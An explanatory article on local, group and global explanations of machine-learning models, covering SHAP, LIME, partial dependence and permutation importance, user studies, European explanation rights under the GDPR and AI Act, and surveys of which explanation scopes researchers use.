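# Local and global explanations of predictive models: why users may need both, and why most methods give only one

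## What local and global explanations of a model are

In machine learning and statistics, a local explanation explains why a predictive model made one particular prediction, and a global explanation explains how the model behaves over all its inputs or a whole dataset. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, a local explanation might be "this applicant had missed three payments", while a global explanation might be "each missed payment lowers the score by ten points". An explanation's scope is how much of the model's behaviour it covers. Group explanations fall between local and global ones and cover a subset of cases. Researchers also call them cohort, regional, subpopulation or "glocal" explanations.

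A predictive model is a rule that turns facts about a case, called features, into a prediction. Features might include income, age, blood pressure or the words in an email. Sometimes a person writes the rule. In machine learning, a program fits it to past cases with known outcomes, and the result can be far too large to read. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a model to predict the risk of death from survey data on 14,407 people. The model used 79 features and added up the outputs of 6,765 small decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions. A doctor could print out every tree and still not know why the model puts one man at high risk, or how its predictions generally change with blood pressure. Explanation methods are meant to answer these kinds of questions.

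Most authors distinguish local from global explanations in about the same way. In Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretability, local methods explain individual predictions and global methods describe how features affect predictions on average. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, also count a method as local if it explains a "group of nearby instances" rather than a single one. Another of Molnar's chapters, *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, gives a clear example of a group explanation, using a model that predicts the sex of penguins from body measurements. The model gives heavier Adelie penguins a lower probability of being female, but weight hardly changes its predictions for Chinstraps. Each of these statements describes the model's predictions for one species, so it covers more than a single bird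 but less than the whole dataset.

The word "global" hides a further difference. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, distinguish three properties that an explanation can have:

- It is single-value global if each feature j gets one number, v_j, that is the same for every case. A ranking of features by importance is of this kind.
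- It is global if each set of features S gets a function, m_S(x_S), whose value depends only on the features in that set. For a single feature this is a curve.
- It is local if the contribution of a feature or set of features, φ_S(x), may depend on every value of the case x.

If an explanation assigns a curve to income, two applicants with the same income must get the same contribution from it, even if they differ in everything else, whereas a local explanation may give them different contributions. Hiabu and colleagues show this with a model of bicycle rentals, where the same hour of the day receives different local contributions on different days, partly because the morning commute matters only on working days. They reserve the unqualified term "global" for the function. Common usage, including Molnar's, counts both the single number and the curve as global explanations.

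### A loan score

Suppose a lender scores applicants as follows:

score = 50 + 2 × (income in thousands − 40) − 10 × (missed payments − 1)

The average applicant earns 40 thousand and has missed one payment, so both brackets are zero and the score is 50. An applicant who earns 45 thousand and has missed three payments gets +10 for income and −20 for missed payments, so the score is 40.

The local explanation is that this applicant scored 40 instead of the average 50 because a higher income added 10 points and two extra missed payments subtracted 20. The global explanation is a pair of straight lines. For every applicant, each extra thousand of income adds 2 points and each extra missed payment subtracts 10.

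Here, local and global explanations can be derived from each other. Reading the income line at 45 and the missed-payments line at 3 gives the local explanation. Plotting many applicants' income contributions against their incomes gives points that fall on the income line. This works because the two features do not interact, so an extra thousand in income adds 2 points regardless of the number of missed payments. The score is a sum of main effects, each due to one feature alone, as in any generalized additive model (a model that adds up one curve per feature).

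Even here, a single number per feature works less well as both a global and a local explanation. Suppose incomes differ from their mean by 10 thousand on average, and the number of missed payments differs from its mean by one. Then the average size of the contribution is 20 points for income and 10 for missed payments, so income is more important globally. For the applicant above, missed payments are more important. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes the general point that a feature can matter globally but not in a particular case, or the reverse.

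Suppose the lender now decides that missed payments are a worse sign in people who could have afforded to pay, so the model subtracts a further (income − 40) × (missed payments − 1) points. Our applicant loses another 5 × 2 = 10 points and scores 30, while an applicant with the same income and one missed payment loses no extra points. The extra 10 points are an interaction, a part of the prediction due to several features jointly, so no line for income alone can contain them.

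### Four common methods

SHAP values are a feature attribution, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe as a list of numbers that shares out credit or blame for a prediction among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the average prediction and reveal the features of the case one at a time, crediting each with the change in the expected prediction. With interactions the order matters, so they average over all orders. Take the changed loan score, and assume that income and missed payments are unrelated among applicants. Reveal income first and the expected score goes from 50 to 60, then missed payments bring it down to 30. Reveal missed payments first and it drops from 50 to 30, and income then changes nothing. Income therefore gets the average of +10 and 0, which is +5, and missed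 payments get the average of −30 and −20, which is −25. The two add up to the 20 points between the average score and this one. (For the original score both orders give +10 and −20.) With M features the general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of features without i, and v(S) is the expected prediction once the values in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee show that no other additive attribution has three properties at once: the contributions add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before whatever the other inputs.

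LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, also explains one prediction, by fitting a simple model that imitates the original near that case. Ribeiro and colleagues first break the case into simple parts; for a text, these are its words. They make many copies with words deleted at random, run the model on each copy, and give more weight to copies closer to the original. Then they fit a linear model to the outputs, using only a few of the words, and its weights are the explanation. LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L measures how far g departs from the complex model f near the case x, π_x is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the explanation consisted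 largely of words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. For the loan applicant, with income and missed payments as inputs, the fit to the original score would recover the weights 2 and −10.

Partial dependence is a curve for one feature, or a surface for two. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, defines it as the average prediction when the chosen feature takes a given value and the other features keep their distribution in the data. To draw the curve for income, one sets every applicant's income to 30 thousand, leaves their missed payments unchanged and averages the scores, then repeats this at 31, 32 and so on and joins the points. For the original loan score, the curve is a straight line with a slope of 2 that passes through 60 at 45 thousand.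 Friedman points out that where a feature's contribution adds to that of the others, the curve describes completely how the prediction varies with that feature. The result is a function, so it is global in the strict sense used by Hiabu and colleagues.

Permutation importance gives one number per feature. *Permutation feature importance*, in the manual for the software library scikit-learn, describes shuffling one feature's values at random among the cases and measuring how much worse the model performs. The lender would give each applicant somebody else's count of missed payments, score everyone again, and compare the new scores with the record of who repaid. This requires known outcomes, which partial dependence does not. The idea goes back to Leo Breiman's work on random forests in 2001. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express it as the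 expected error with the feature scrambled divided by the expected error without scrambling. A ratio of 2 means that the error doubles, and a ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature. The ratio can fall below 1, for instance when a model treats a bad sign as a good one.

### What scope leaves open

All four methods work on a finished model and don't need access to its internals. This is usually called post-hoc explanation. The alternative is to train a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula. Either approach can give both local and global explanations, even though two of the best-known post-hoc methods are local and a readable model can be read as a whole. In a decision tree, one case's path from top to bottom explains a single prediction, and the whole tree, if it is small, explains the model. Among post-hoc methods, SHAP values can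 explain a single prediction and partial dependence can explain the model as a whole.

Authors also use the terminology differently. Sarpong and Commey reserve "interpretability" for a property of the model itself, the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure alone, and treat attribution as one narrow kind of explanation among several. Many other authors use the words interchangeably. Interpretability and attribution also overlap in practice. *Methods Overview* explains a linear model's prediction by multiplying each feature value by its coefficient, then subtracting the average of that product over the data. For our applicant's income that is 2 × 45 − 2 × 40 = 10. This result is the SHAP value, which is an attribution, even though the calculation only involves reading the formula.

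The audience for an explanation affects its form and length, but not whether it is local or global. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a machine learning practitioner may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of how variables depend on one another probabilistically), while a lay person would do better with a few weighted features. The +10 and −20 are a local explanation whether they reach the applicant as a sentence in a letter or an auditor as a row in a spreadsheet. A person's role also doesn't determine which scope they want. An auditor may be looking into a single complaint, and an applicant may want to know how the lender scores everybody.

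### Hard cases

Suppose the lender, using the original score, refuses everyone below 45. Then anyone who earns 45 thousand or less and has missed three or more payments is certain to be refused, because the highest score they can get is 40. *Methods Overview* and Carrillo and colleagues both list rules of this type, called anchors, among the local methods, since an anchor states which feature values are enough to fix a given prediction whatever the other features are. But if 200 applicants fit the description, the rule applies to 200 predictions and leaves out whatever is particular to any one of them. An applicant with an income of 30 thousand and four missed payments scores 0, but gets the same reason as one who scored 40. The rule is best read as a group explanation that a lender can also use, with some loss of detail, to answer one person. Its scope also depends on the dataset. If those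 200 were the only applicants the lender ever had, the same rule would be a global explanation of its refusals.

A chart of SHAP values for every case is harder to classify as local or global. Lundberg and colleagues draw one for their mortality model, with a row for each feature and a dot for each person, placed according to how much that feature raised or lowered the person's predicted risk. Each dot is a local explanation of one feature's part in one prediction. *Designing Explainable Predictive Machine Learning Artifacts* (2023) classes such summary charts as global, but heat maps of the same values as both local and global. By the strict definition of Hiabu and colleagues, collecting the dots does not make them a global explanation, because each still depends on all of that person's features. Many people in the mortality data have a blood pressure of 180, for example, but its effect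 on their predicted risk differs with their age. Still, the chart shows that the rare, large effects are nearly all increases in risk, so an unusual measurement can raise a person's predicted risk a lot but seldom lower it much. No single dot could show this. It describes the model's behaviour over the whole dataset, so it is a global explanation drawn from local ones.

Carrillo and colleagues call partial dependence a global method but list it under both scopes, because a reader can look up one person's value on each feature's curve and treat the results as an explanation of that person's prediction. This works for the original loan score, where the curves give +10 and −20. Adding the interaction to the score leaves the curves unchanged, because the extra term averages to zero across applicants. The curves still correctly describe how the average score changes with each feature. But for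 our applicant they also still give +10 and −20, for a total of 40, when the model's score is 30.

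## The argument that users need both kinds of explanation

The argument for giving users both local and global explanations has three premises:

1. People who build a model, use it, regulate it or are subject to its decisions ask questions of different scope.
2. Often one person needs both kinds of answer. A caseworker, for example, has to judge a single prediction and also know when to rely on the model.
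3. An answer of one scope does not answer a question of the other.

If different people ask different questions, and one kind of explanation cannot replace the other, then a bank or hospital accountable to all of them must be able to produce both kinds. This would hold even if no individual ever wanted more than one. A stronger conclusion, that individual users should see both, also needs the premise about the caseworker. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion fairly well, but there is little evidence for the stronger one, and some counts against it.

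### Who asks which questions

Researchers in several fields have matched kinds of user with kinds of explanation. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, which discusses programs that process text, Calderon and Reichart (2024) assign local explanations to customers and physicians, who care about a decision about one person, and global explanations to scientists and business managers, who look for broader patterns. Developers may want a local explanation when they debug an unusual case and a global one when they try to improve part of the model.

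*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Process Mining* (Mehdiyev and Fettke, 2020) makes a similar division for models that predict how a business process will turn out, such as whether a support desk will pass on a fault it could have fixed itself. Experts who have to justify individual predictions get local explanations, and the managers who own the process and plan changes to it get global ones. Regulators get both, first for the whole model and then for single decisions.

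In *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020) start from the rules that banks must follow. Financial supervisors expect a bank to show how it built its model, how the model behaves and what it assumes, which calls for a global explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets customers contest an automated decision, which calls for a local explanation of that decision. Bücker and colleagues conclude that a bank must be able to give both.

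| Mapping | Local | Global | Both, or either | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calderon and Reichart | Customers, physicians | Scientists, business managers | Developers | The authors' judgement |
| Mehdiyev and Fettke | Domain experts | Process owners | Regulators, supervisory boards | Illustrative scenarios |
| Bücker and colleagues | Customers, credit officers | Financial supervisors | Banks | Regulatory texts |

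All three mappings assign local explanations to people who deal with one case at a time. They differ most over regulators. In the credit-scoring mapping, supervisors mainly need to understand the model as a whole, while in the process-mining mapping they then inspect single decisions. Calderon and Reichart suggest that a regulator might only need to compare groups, by checking that a model performs about equally well on two subpopulations.

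None of the three is based on asking users what they need. The credit-scoring mapping has the firmest basis, since a legal duty creates a need whether or not anybody feels it, but it covers only one industry. Calderon and Reichart used a language model to sort about 2,000 papers on explaining text models and found that different research fields favour different methods. This is weak evidence about what users need, because researchers may choose a method for convenience. Calderon and Reichart suspect that SHAP and LIME are popular outside their field because the software is easy to use.

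A job title is also only a rough guide to whether a user needs local or global explanations. Mehdiyev and Fettke assign global explanations to process owners, but they also propose a method for "domain experts or process owners" that they call local. The method sorts cases into clusters and fits one decision tree to each, so its explanations are closer to group explanations. Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021), in *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, argue that no general mapping exists from users' needs to the properties of methods. Because the relationship between needs and properties is many-to-many, they recommend matching them separately for each application.

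Interviews give somewhat better support for the premise. In 2020, Liao, Gruen and Miller published a study based on interviews with designers of explainable systems, which led to a list of questions that users ask. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) used a later version of the list to choose explanations for its own study. "How?" is a global question, about the model's overall logic. "Why?", "Why not?" and "How to be that?" are local questions, about one prediction and what would change it. The list suggests that both kinds of question come up in practice, although designers know their users only second-hand. It does not show that different people ask the local and global questions.

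### When one person needs both

The most detailed study of a single group of users suggests that they need both kinds of explanation, but at different times. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who screen reports of child abuse and decide which to investigate. The county was introducing a linear model with 461 features. The model estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years, and converts that estimate into a score from 1 to 20.

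Zytek and colleagues first gave three teams of screeners old reports with the model's score but no explanation. Each team decided seven to nine cases. The screeners tended to ignore a score that contradicted their intuition, and one team said afterwards that they "wish we knew how we got to the score". In interviews, the screeners said they wanted to know both why the model had made a particular prediction, which is a local question, and what steps it takes in making predictions, which is a global one.

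The researchers then built displays to answer such questions and tested four of them:

- The case details list each factor's SHAP value for the child in question.
- The sandbox shows how the score would change if some facts of the case were different.
- The factor distributions describe past cases with a given score, including the share of those children whom the authorities removed from home.
- The global factor importance ranks all factors by permutation importance.

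Thirteen screeners and 12 data or social scientists with no screening experience each worked through seven cases. The cases used synthetic data and real descriptions with the names changed. After each case, participants said which displays had helped. The screeners completed 73 case analyses and the non-experts 75.

| Display | Scope | Helpful to screeners | Helpful to non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
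| Case details | Local | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Sandbox | Local | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Factor distributions | Group | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Global factor importance | Global | 0% | 0% |

Nobody reported any use for the global display when deciding a case. This counts against the claim that a caseworker needs both kinds of explanation at once. A team spends only five to ten minutes on a case, and screeners had already told the researchers that the importance ranking was intuitive but probably too much to take in while deciding. They thought it would be useful for training.

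The zero is weaker evidence against the argument than it looks, though. Participants rated the displays case by case, and a ranking that is the same for all seven cases is unlikely to seem helpful for any one of them, even if reading it once improved their understanding of the model. Permutation importance is also among the least informative global explanations. It shows that a factor matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the risk, or at what values. The factor distributions are more informative, and screeners found them helpful in a fifth of cases. They show how often a given score was followed by a removal, which is directly relevant to how much to rely on that score.

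The screeners also cared about some global information. They trusted the model less when it left out a factor they knew to be important. Which factors a model uses is a fact about the whole model, but the screeners could learn this from the case details, which at that stage listed every factor. A local display can therefore carry some global information.

Doctors may have a stronger need for general knowledge of a model because they may have to overrule it. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a one-day workshop with 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers. A participant from healthcare said that clinicians must know a diagnostic model's failure modes and understand how it works before they feel comfortable vetoing it. Another wanted clinicians to see how confident the model is in each suggested diagnosis. Together,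 these comments suggest that doctors need both kinds of information, but they are only two people's opinions. Participants also noted that clinicians may have no time for the necessary training, and suggested that a new profession might emerge to translate for them.

Subject knowledge may also help users know when to rely on a model. In the Colorado study, non-experts said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for screeners. One non-expert had no idea what was going on in a case and deferred to the model completely. Both groups had the same displays, so the explanations cannot account for the difference.

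Developers are more likely to want both kinds at once, and Gamut, a visual tool for data scientists, shows local and global explanations on one screen. All of this evidence is about what people ask for or say they find helpful, whereas controlled comparisons measure how well people perform with each kind.

### Whether one kind of answer can replace the other

A single local explanation is not enough to determine the general rule. The applicant in the loan example earns 45 thousand, has missed three payments and scores 40. The local explanation is that, compared with the average score of 50, income adds 10 points and missed payments subtract 20. The lender's rule subtracts 10 points for each missed payment, which cannot be worked out from this explanation alone.

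Suppose a second lender treats income the same way but subtracts a flat 25 points from anyone who has missed two or more payments. A fifth of its applicants lose these points, so the average deduction is 5 points. Our applicant loses 25, which is 20 more than average. If the average score is again 50, the second lender's local explanation is also +10 for income and −20 for missed payments.

The two lenders give the same explanation for the same score, but they would score a slightly different applicant differently. With two missed payments instead of three, our applicant would score 50 at the first lender and still 40 at the second. Anyone who concluded from the explanation that each missed payment lowers the score by 10 points would be right only about the first lender. When features interact, a local explanation can also mislead in other ways about a feature's general effect.

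The premise is weaker in the other direction because a set of curves, unlike a ranking of features, can replace a local explanation if the features do not interact. The first lender's applicants could work out their own local explanations from its two lines. If the features interact, as in the changed loan score, the curves can give the wrong total.

Many local explanations together can give a partial global one. Calderon and Reichart consider society's interest in a model mainly global, but say that accumulated local evidence can partly serve it. The Colorado screeners were well placed to learn in this way. In a linear model, a factor's contribution depends only on its own value, so somebody who reads the case details every day will gradually learn how the model treats a child's age or a previous report. The refused applicant cannot learn this way because they see only one explanation.

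The argument that users need both kinds of explanation is strongest for people who see a single decision from a model whose features interact, and weakest for those who see many decisions from a simple model.

### Users who need only one kind

The main objection to the argument is that some users need only one kind of explanation. A person turned down for a loan may want to dispute that decision and have no interest in how the lender scores anybody else. A regulator comparing error rates for men and women may never need to look at an individual case.

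The study by State and colleagues supports the objection in the case of the refused applicant. They invited about thirty experts on European data protection law, received nine valid questionnaires, and held six follow-up interviews. In the scenario, a bank uses a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to decide on loans. The experts took the role of the bank's legal consultant and judged explanations meant for an ordinary customer. They saw two rejected applications, one from a customer the model had correctly classed as high-risk and one from a customer it had wrongly classed as high-risk.

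Every expert saw a global SHAP chart, which averages SHAP values over many cases, and two out of three local explanations:

- A local SHAP chart shows how much each feature contributed to this decision.
- DiCE gives examples of similar applicants whom the model would have accepted.
- LORE gives the rule that led to the rejection, and a second rule that would have led to acceptance.

The experts did not think the global chart helped customers contest a decision. They wanted some reference to the customer's own case, and one found it impossible to "build up a coherent argument solely on this explanation". When asked to compare the explanations, they preferred the local ones. A small majority thought the DiCE examples would let a customer contest the decision. The experts were evenly divided on local SHAP, though one thought it would at least show customers where to inquire further.

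This is a small study, and its design may have favoured the local explanations. The global chart always came first, when the experts were least familiar with the material, and it was the only global method. It gives each feature a single average, so it cannot show how the model treats different values of that feature. The result is evidence against giving customers a chart of average importance, but it provides little evidence about a curve on which customers could find their own position.

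The local explanations also left a gap. Most of the experts considered local SHAP and DiCE inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair, and one could not see how the DiCE examples would help an individual to assess the risk of discrimination. There is a simple reason for this. To find out whether a lender treats people from one district worse than others, an applicant needs to know how similar people from elsewhere fared, and no account of a single case contains that. An applicant who wants to correct a wrong entry in their file may need only a local explanation, but one who suspects discrimination needs at least a group explanation as well. (The experts did not think that the global chart met this need either.)

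State and colleagues conclude that a combination of global and local methods would be better than either alone. Their evidence is limited. Only two of the six interviewees expressed a preference, and both favoured a combination, one with the global explanation first. In the questionnaires, one suggestion was to combine the two and another was to use only local explanations in words. Still, one expert wrote "I need to know how the model works" and wanted the same information whatever the outcome of the decision.

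The objection refutes the claim that every user needs both kinds of explanation. The weaker conclusion still holds, because the applicant and the regulator need different things and the bank has to answer both. The objection also shows that an explanation's purpose matters more than the recipient's role, since the same applicant may need a local explanation for one complaint and a broader one for another.

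### What European law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The wording does not settle whether this information should be about the system or about the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), a dispute over a credit score.

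A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally, which is close to a global explanation with a single value per feature. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this information did not let her understand how the agency had made its prediction about her, and that it even suggested her credit standing was very good.

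CK then asked a Viennese court to enforce that ruling. The court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the agency would have to disclose. The list mixed the two scopes. It included CK's own data and the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor, which together make up a local explanation. It also included the mathematical formula and the intervals within which different data receive the same value, which are part of the rule for everybody. Those intervals would distinguish the two lenders above. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the year around her assessment, so that CK could check the information.

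The Court of Justice did not go that far. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a person a right to an explanation of both how the decision-making mechanism works and the result. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using that person's data to reach a specific result, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court added that, for credit profiling of this kind, the Viennese court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

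The judgment therefore requires a local account. The Court's reference to the mechanism concerns how one person's data were used to produce one result, although it sounds global. Explaining how different data would have changed that result also concerns a single case. A company can probably comply without describing how its model behaves over all applicants, if it explains enough of the general procedure for the person to understand it.

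However, a list of contributions alone may not be enough. Suppose both lenders in the example refuse anyone who scores below 45. Each would tell our applicant "+10 for income, −20 for missed payments". With one fewer missed payment, the first lender would have granted the loan, but the second would still have refused it. The kind of explanation the Court suggested would reveal this difference, but the SHAP values do not.

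The judgment also allows an official to see more than the person does. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must submit that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may have. A judge could examine the full formula while the applicant receives a short account of their own case. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case (2026), in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, reported that these were still under negotiation.

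Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. The GDPR right discussed above concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit assessment. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider adverse, they can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

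The main elements of a decision call for a local explanation. The system's role is more general, but it concerns the organisation's procedure, not the model's behaviour. If Article 86 applied to the Colorado screeners, they might have to explain that a team sees the score, discusses the case and is free to disagree, but it is not clear that they would have to explain how the score varies with a child's age. Neither Article 86 nor the GDPR right clearly entitles an individual to a full global explanation of a model. The demand for one comes mainly from supervisory rules, such as those Bücker and colleagues describe for banks.

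It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, and recent amendments left it unchanged, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte (2026). Those amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), do not alter Article 86 itself, but they postpone until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk and set out the duties attached to them. Depending on how the law is read, people may have had the right since August 2026, or it may have no practical effect until the classification rules apply.

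Another amended provision supports the later date. If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules begin to apply, the Act covers its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that. Read literally, a lender could keep using today's credit-scoring model after December 2027 without having to answer requests under Article 86, as long as it made no significant changes to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

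## Whether most explanation methods are local, and why

Authors often call local explanations the most common kind without counting them. In *Explainable AI*, for example, Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) say this about explanations for deep neural networks but give no figures. Researchers who have counted get different answers depending on which papers they include. Papers that apply explanation methods to practical problems mostly give local explanations. Much recent research at the leading machine-learning conferences instead studies parts of a model across many inputs, which is closer to a global explanation.

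### Counts of applied papers

Of the 512 journal articles reviewed in *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saarela and Podgorelec, 2024), 53% used only local explanations and 29% used both local and global ones. At most the remaining 18% used only global explanations, so local explanations appeared in 82% of the articles and global ones in at most 47%.

In February 2024, they searched the research database Web of Science for articles published since January 2021 that mentioned "explainable artificial intelligence" or "XAI" together with a word such as "application" or "process". The search returned 664 articles. They dropped 143, mostly because these introduced a new method or a classification of methods without applying it to a specific problem. The two reviewers divided up the articles and filled in a questionnaire for each, which asked whether the article focused on local or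 global explanations. They discussed the uncertain cases. Health was the most common field, and 59% of the articles used neural networks.

This count probably misses many global explanations. As Saarela and Podgorelec point out, many papers use decision trees or logistic regression (a formula that weights each feature) but don't list them as explanation methods, because people can read such models directly. A paper that reports its model's weights but never mentions explainable AI would not turn up in the search.

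A larger sample gives a similar result for models that process text. Calderon and Reichart classed 57.3% of papers within natural language processing, the field that builds such models, as local, and 61.7% of papers from other fields. They used a language model to label the papers from titles and abstracts alone, which often left the scope unclear. In those cases, they counted a paper as local if it used feature attribution or explanations in words, and as global if it studied the model's internal components. A paper that averaged attributions over a whole dataset would therefore count as local unless its abstract made the scope clear. When one of them labelled 100 papers by hand, the labels for scope agreed in 81% of cases, compared with at least 92% for every other property.

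Reviews of single fields vary much more:

- In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, 80.3% of studies gave only local explanations, 14.8% gave both kinds and 3.3% gave only global ones.
- *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers explanations that researchers tested with users. It counts 69 studies with local explanations, nine with both kinds and four with only global ones.
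- *Interpretable and explainable artificial intelligence for wearable sensor-based fall risk assessment* found the opposite. Most studies of older people's risk of falling gave global explanations, such as rules, model coefficients or charts of feature importance.
- In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, 61 studies explained their models. Of these, 45 ranked features by importance, nine used SHAP and one used LIME.

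All of these reviews count studies, but the claim that most *methods* are local could also be about how many different methods exist. *Exploring the Applications of Explainability in Wearable Data Analytics* counts methods and finds 15 local and 10 global ones in its field. This kind of count gives a method used in one study the same weight as a method used in fifty, so it is weak evidence of what users of a model are likely to see.

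### What researchers study and what practitioners use

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, counted the kind of paper that Saarela and Podgorelec mostly left out. They collected 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, by searching abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability" and then using a language model to pick out the papers that were mainly about explaining models. The language model also answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, and according to its answers, 77% proposed a new method.

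They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and asked each about a recent project. The results of the two studies differ sharply:

| Kind of explanation | Papers mainly about it | Survey respondents who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-based explanation | 31% | 29.4% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 11.8% |
| Feature attribution | 18% | 70.6% |

Concept-based explanations describe a model's behaviour in terms of ideas that people recognise, such as "striped" or "has wheels", instead of raw inputs such as pixels. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Its share of the papers rose from 8% to 17% at ICML and from 18% to 23% at NeurIPS between 2023 and 2024, and from 20% to 30% at ICLR between 2024 and 2025.

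None of the 20 questions was about scope, so readers have to infer it from the topic. Much of the work on concepts and internal components looks for patterns across many inputs. For example, to show that part of a network responds to French, a researcher has to run the network on many texts in French and in other languages. Calderon and Reichart therefore classify mechanistic interpretability as global. But researchers can also trace how a network's parts produced one answer, which is a local explanation, and a concept-based method can identify which concepts mattered for a single image. So the figures don't measure what share of the research is global, only that most papers on explanation at these conferences are now about something other than feature attribution.

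Part of the gap between the papers and the survey comes from how the researchers counted. A paper counted towards a topic only if it presented that topic as its main subject, whereas respondents could name every kind of method they had used in a project. The two groups also have different aims, because conferences favour new methods, while a team that needs to explain a model can use a method from 2017.

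Both sets of figures are rough. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The survey was small, and 70.6% of its respondents worked in academia. Its questions did not distinguish between explaining single predictions and explaining whole models. Feature attribution can do either, so we cannot count all of the 70.6% of respondents who used it as users of local explanations.

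### How the classification of SHAP changes the count

SHAP is so widely used that the result of a count of local and global methods can depend on how it is classified. Saarela and Podgorelec name SHAP and LIME as the two most common local methods. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) gives SHAP as an example of a global method, and *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) lists it as both. All three classifications are defensible because people use SHAP values both to explain single predictions and in charts of a whole dataset, like the one for the mortality model.

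In the review *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, 22 studies used an explanation method, 21 of them SHAP and one LIME. If SHAP counts as a local method, all 22 studies used local methods. However, most of them presented their results as charts that rank the features over the whole dataset, so they gave readers a global explanation.

A review's entry rules can also affect whether it finds that local explanations dominate. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) admitted only models that came with a global explanation. Of the 40 models that were too complex to read directly, 18 were combinations of several models explained with SHAP, which was the most common approach. The review therefore counts SHAP as a source of global explanations. Because of its entry rule, it could not have found that local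 explanations dominate, even if most researchers in the field use them.

Saarela and Podgorelec do not report how many of their "local only" articles used SHAP, or which charts those articles contained. If many included a chart of the whole dataset, the share that gave only local explanations could be well below 53%. Most applied papers probably use methods that explain one prediction at a time, but it is less certain that most show readers only local explanations.

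### Proposed reasons for the preference

Apart from computing cost, authors have suggested five main reasons why local explanations are so common:

1. Early global methods gave one number per feature, which hid how the feature affected predictions.
2. A short summary of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, while a local explanation can be accurate for nearby cases.
3. A pixel or a word position has no fixed meaning across inputs, so it is hard to describe its general effect.
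4. Many models inform decisions about individuals, who want to know about their own case.
5. People choose methods that are popular and come with convenient software.

Nobody has directly tested how much each of these contributes. Survey evidence suggests that convenience affects which method people choose, but not that it makes them choose local explanations. Differences between fields suggest that the type of data matters, and perhaps the need to explain individual decisions does too. The points about importance scores and short summaries are sound arguments about what explanations can do, but it is conjecture that they led people to prefer local ones.

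### The limits of early importance scores

According to Hiabu and colleagues, research first concentrated on methods that give each feature a single importance score, and later turned to local methods such as LIME and SHAP. In their view, the major reason was that local methods give a fuller picture, especially when a feature's effect is nonlinear or depends on other features.

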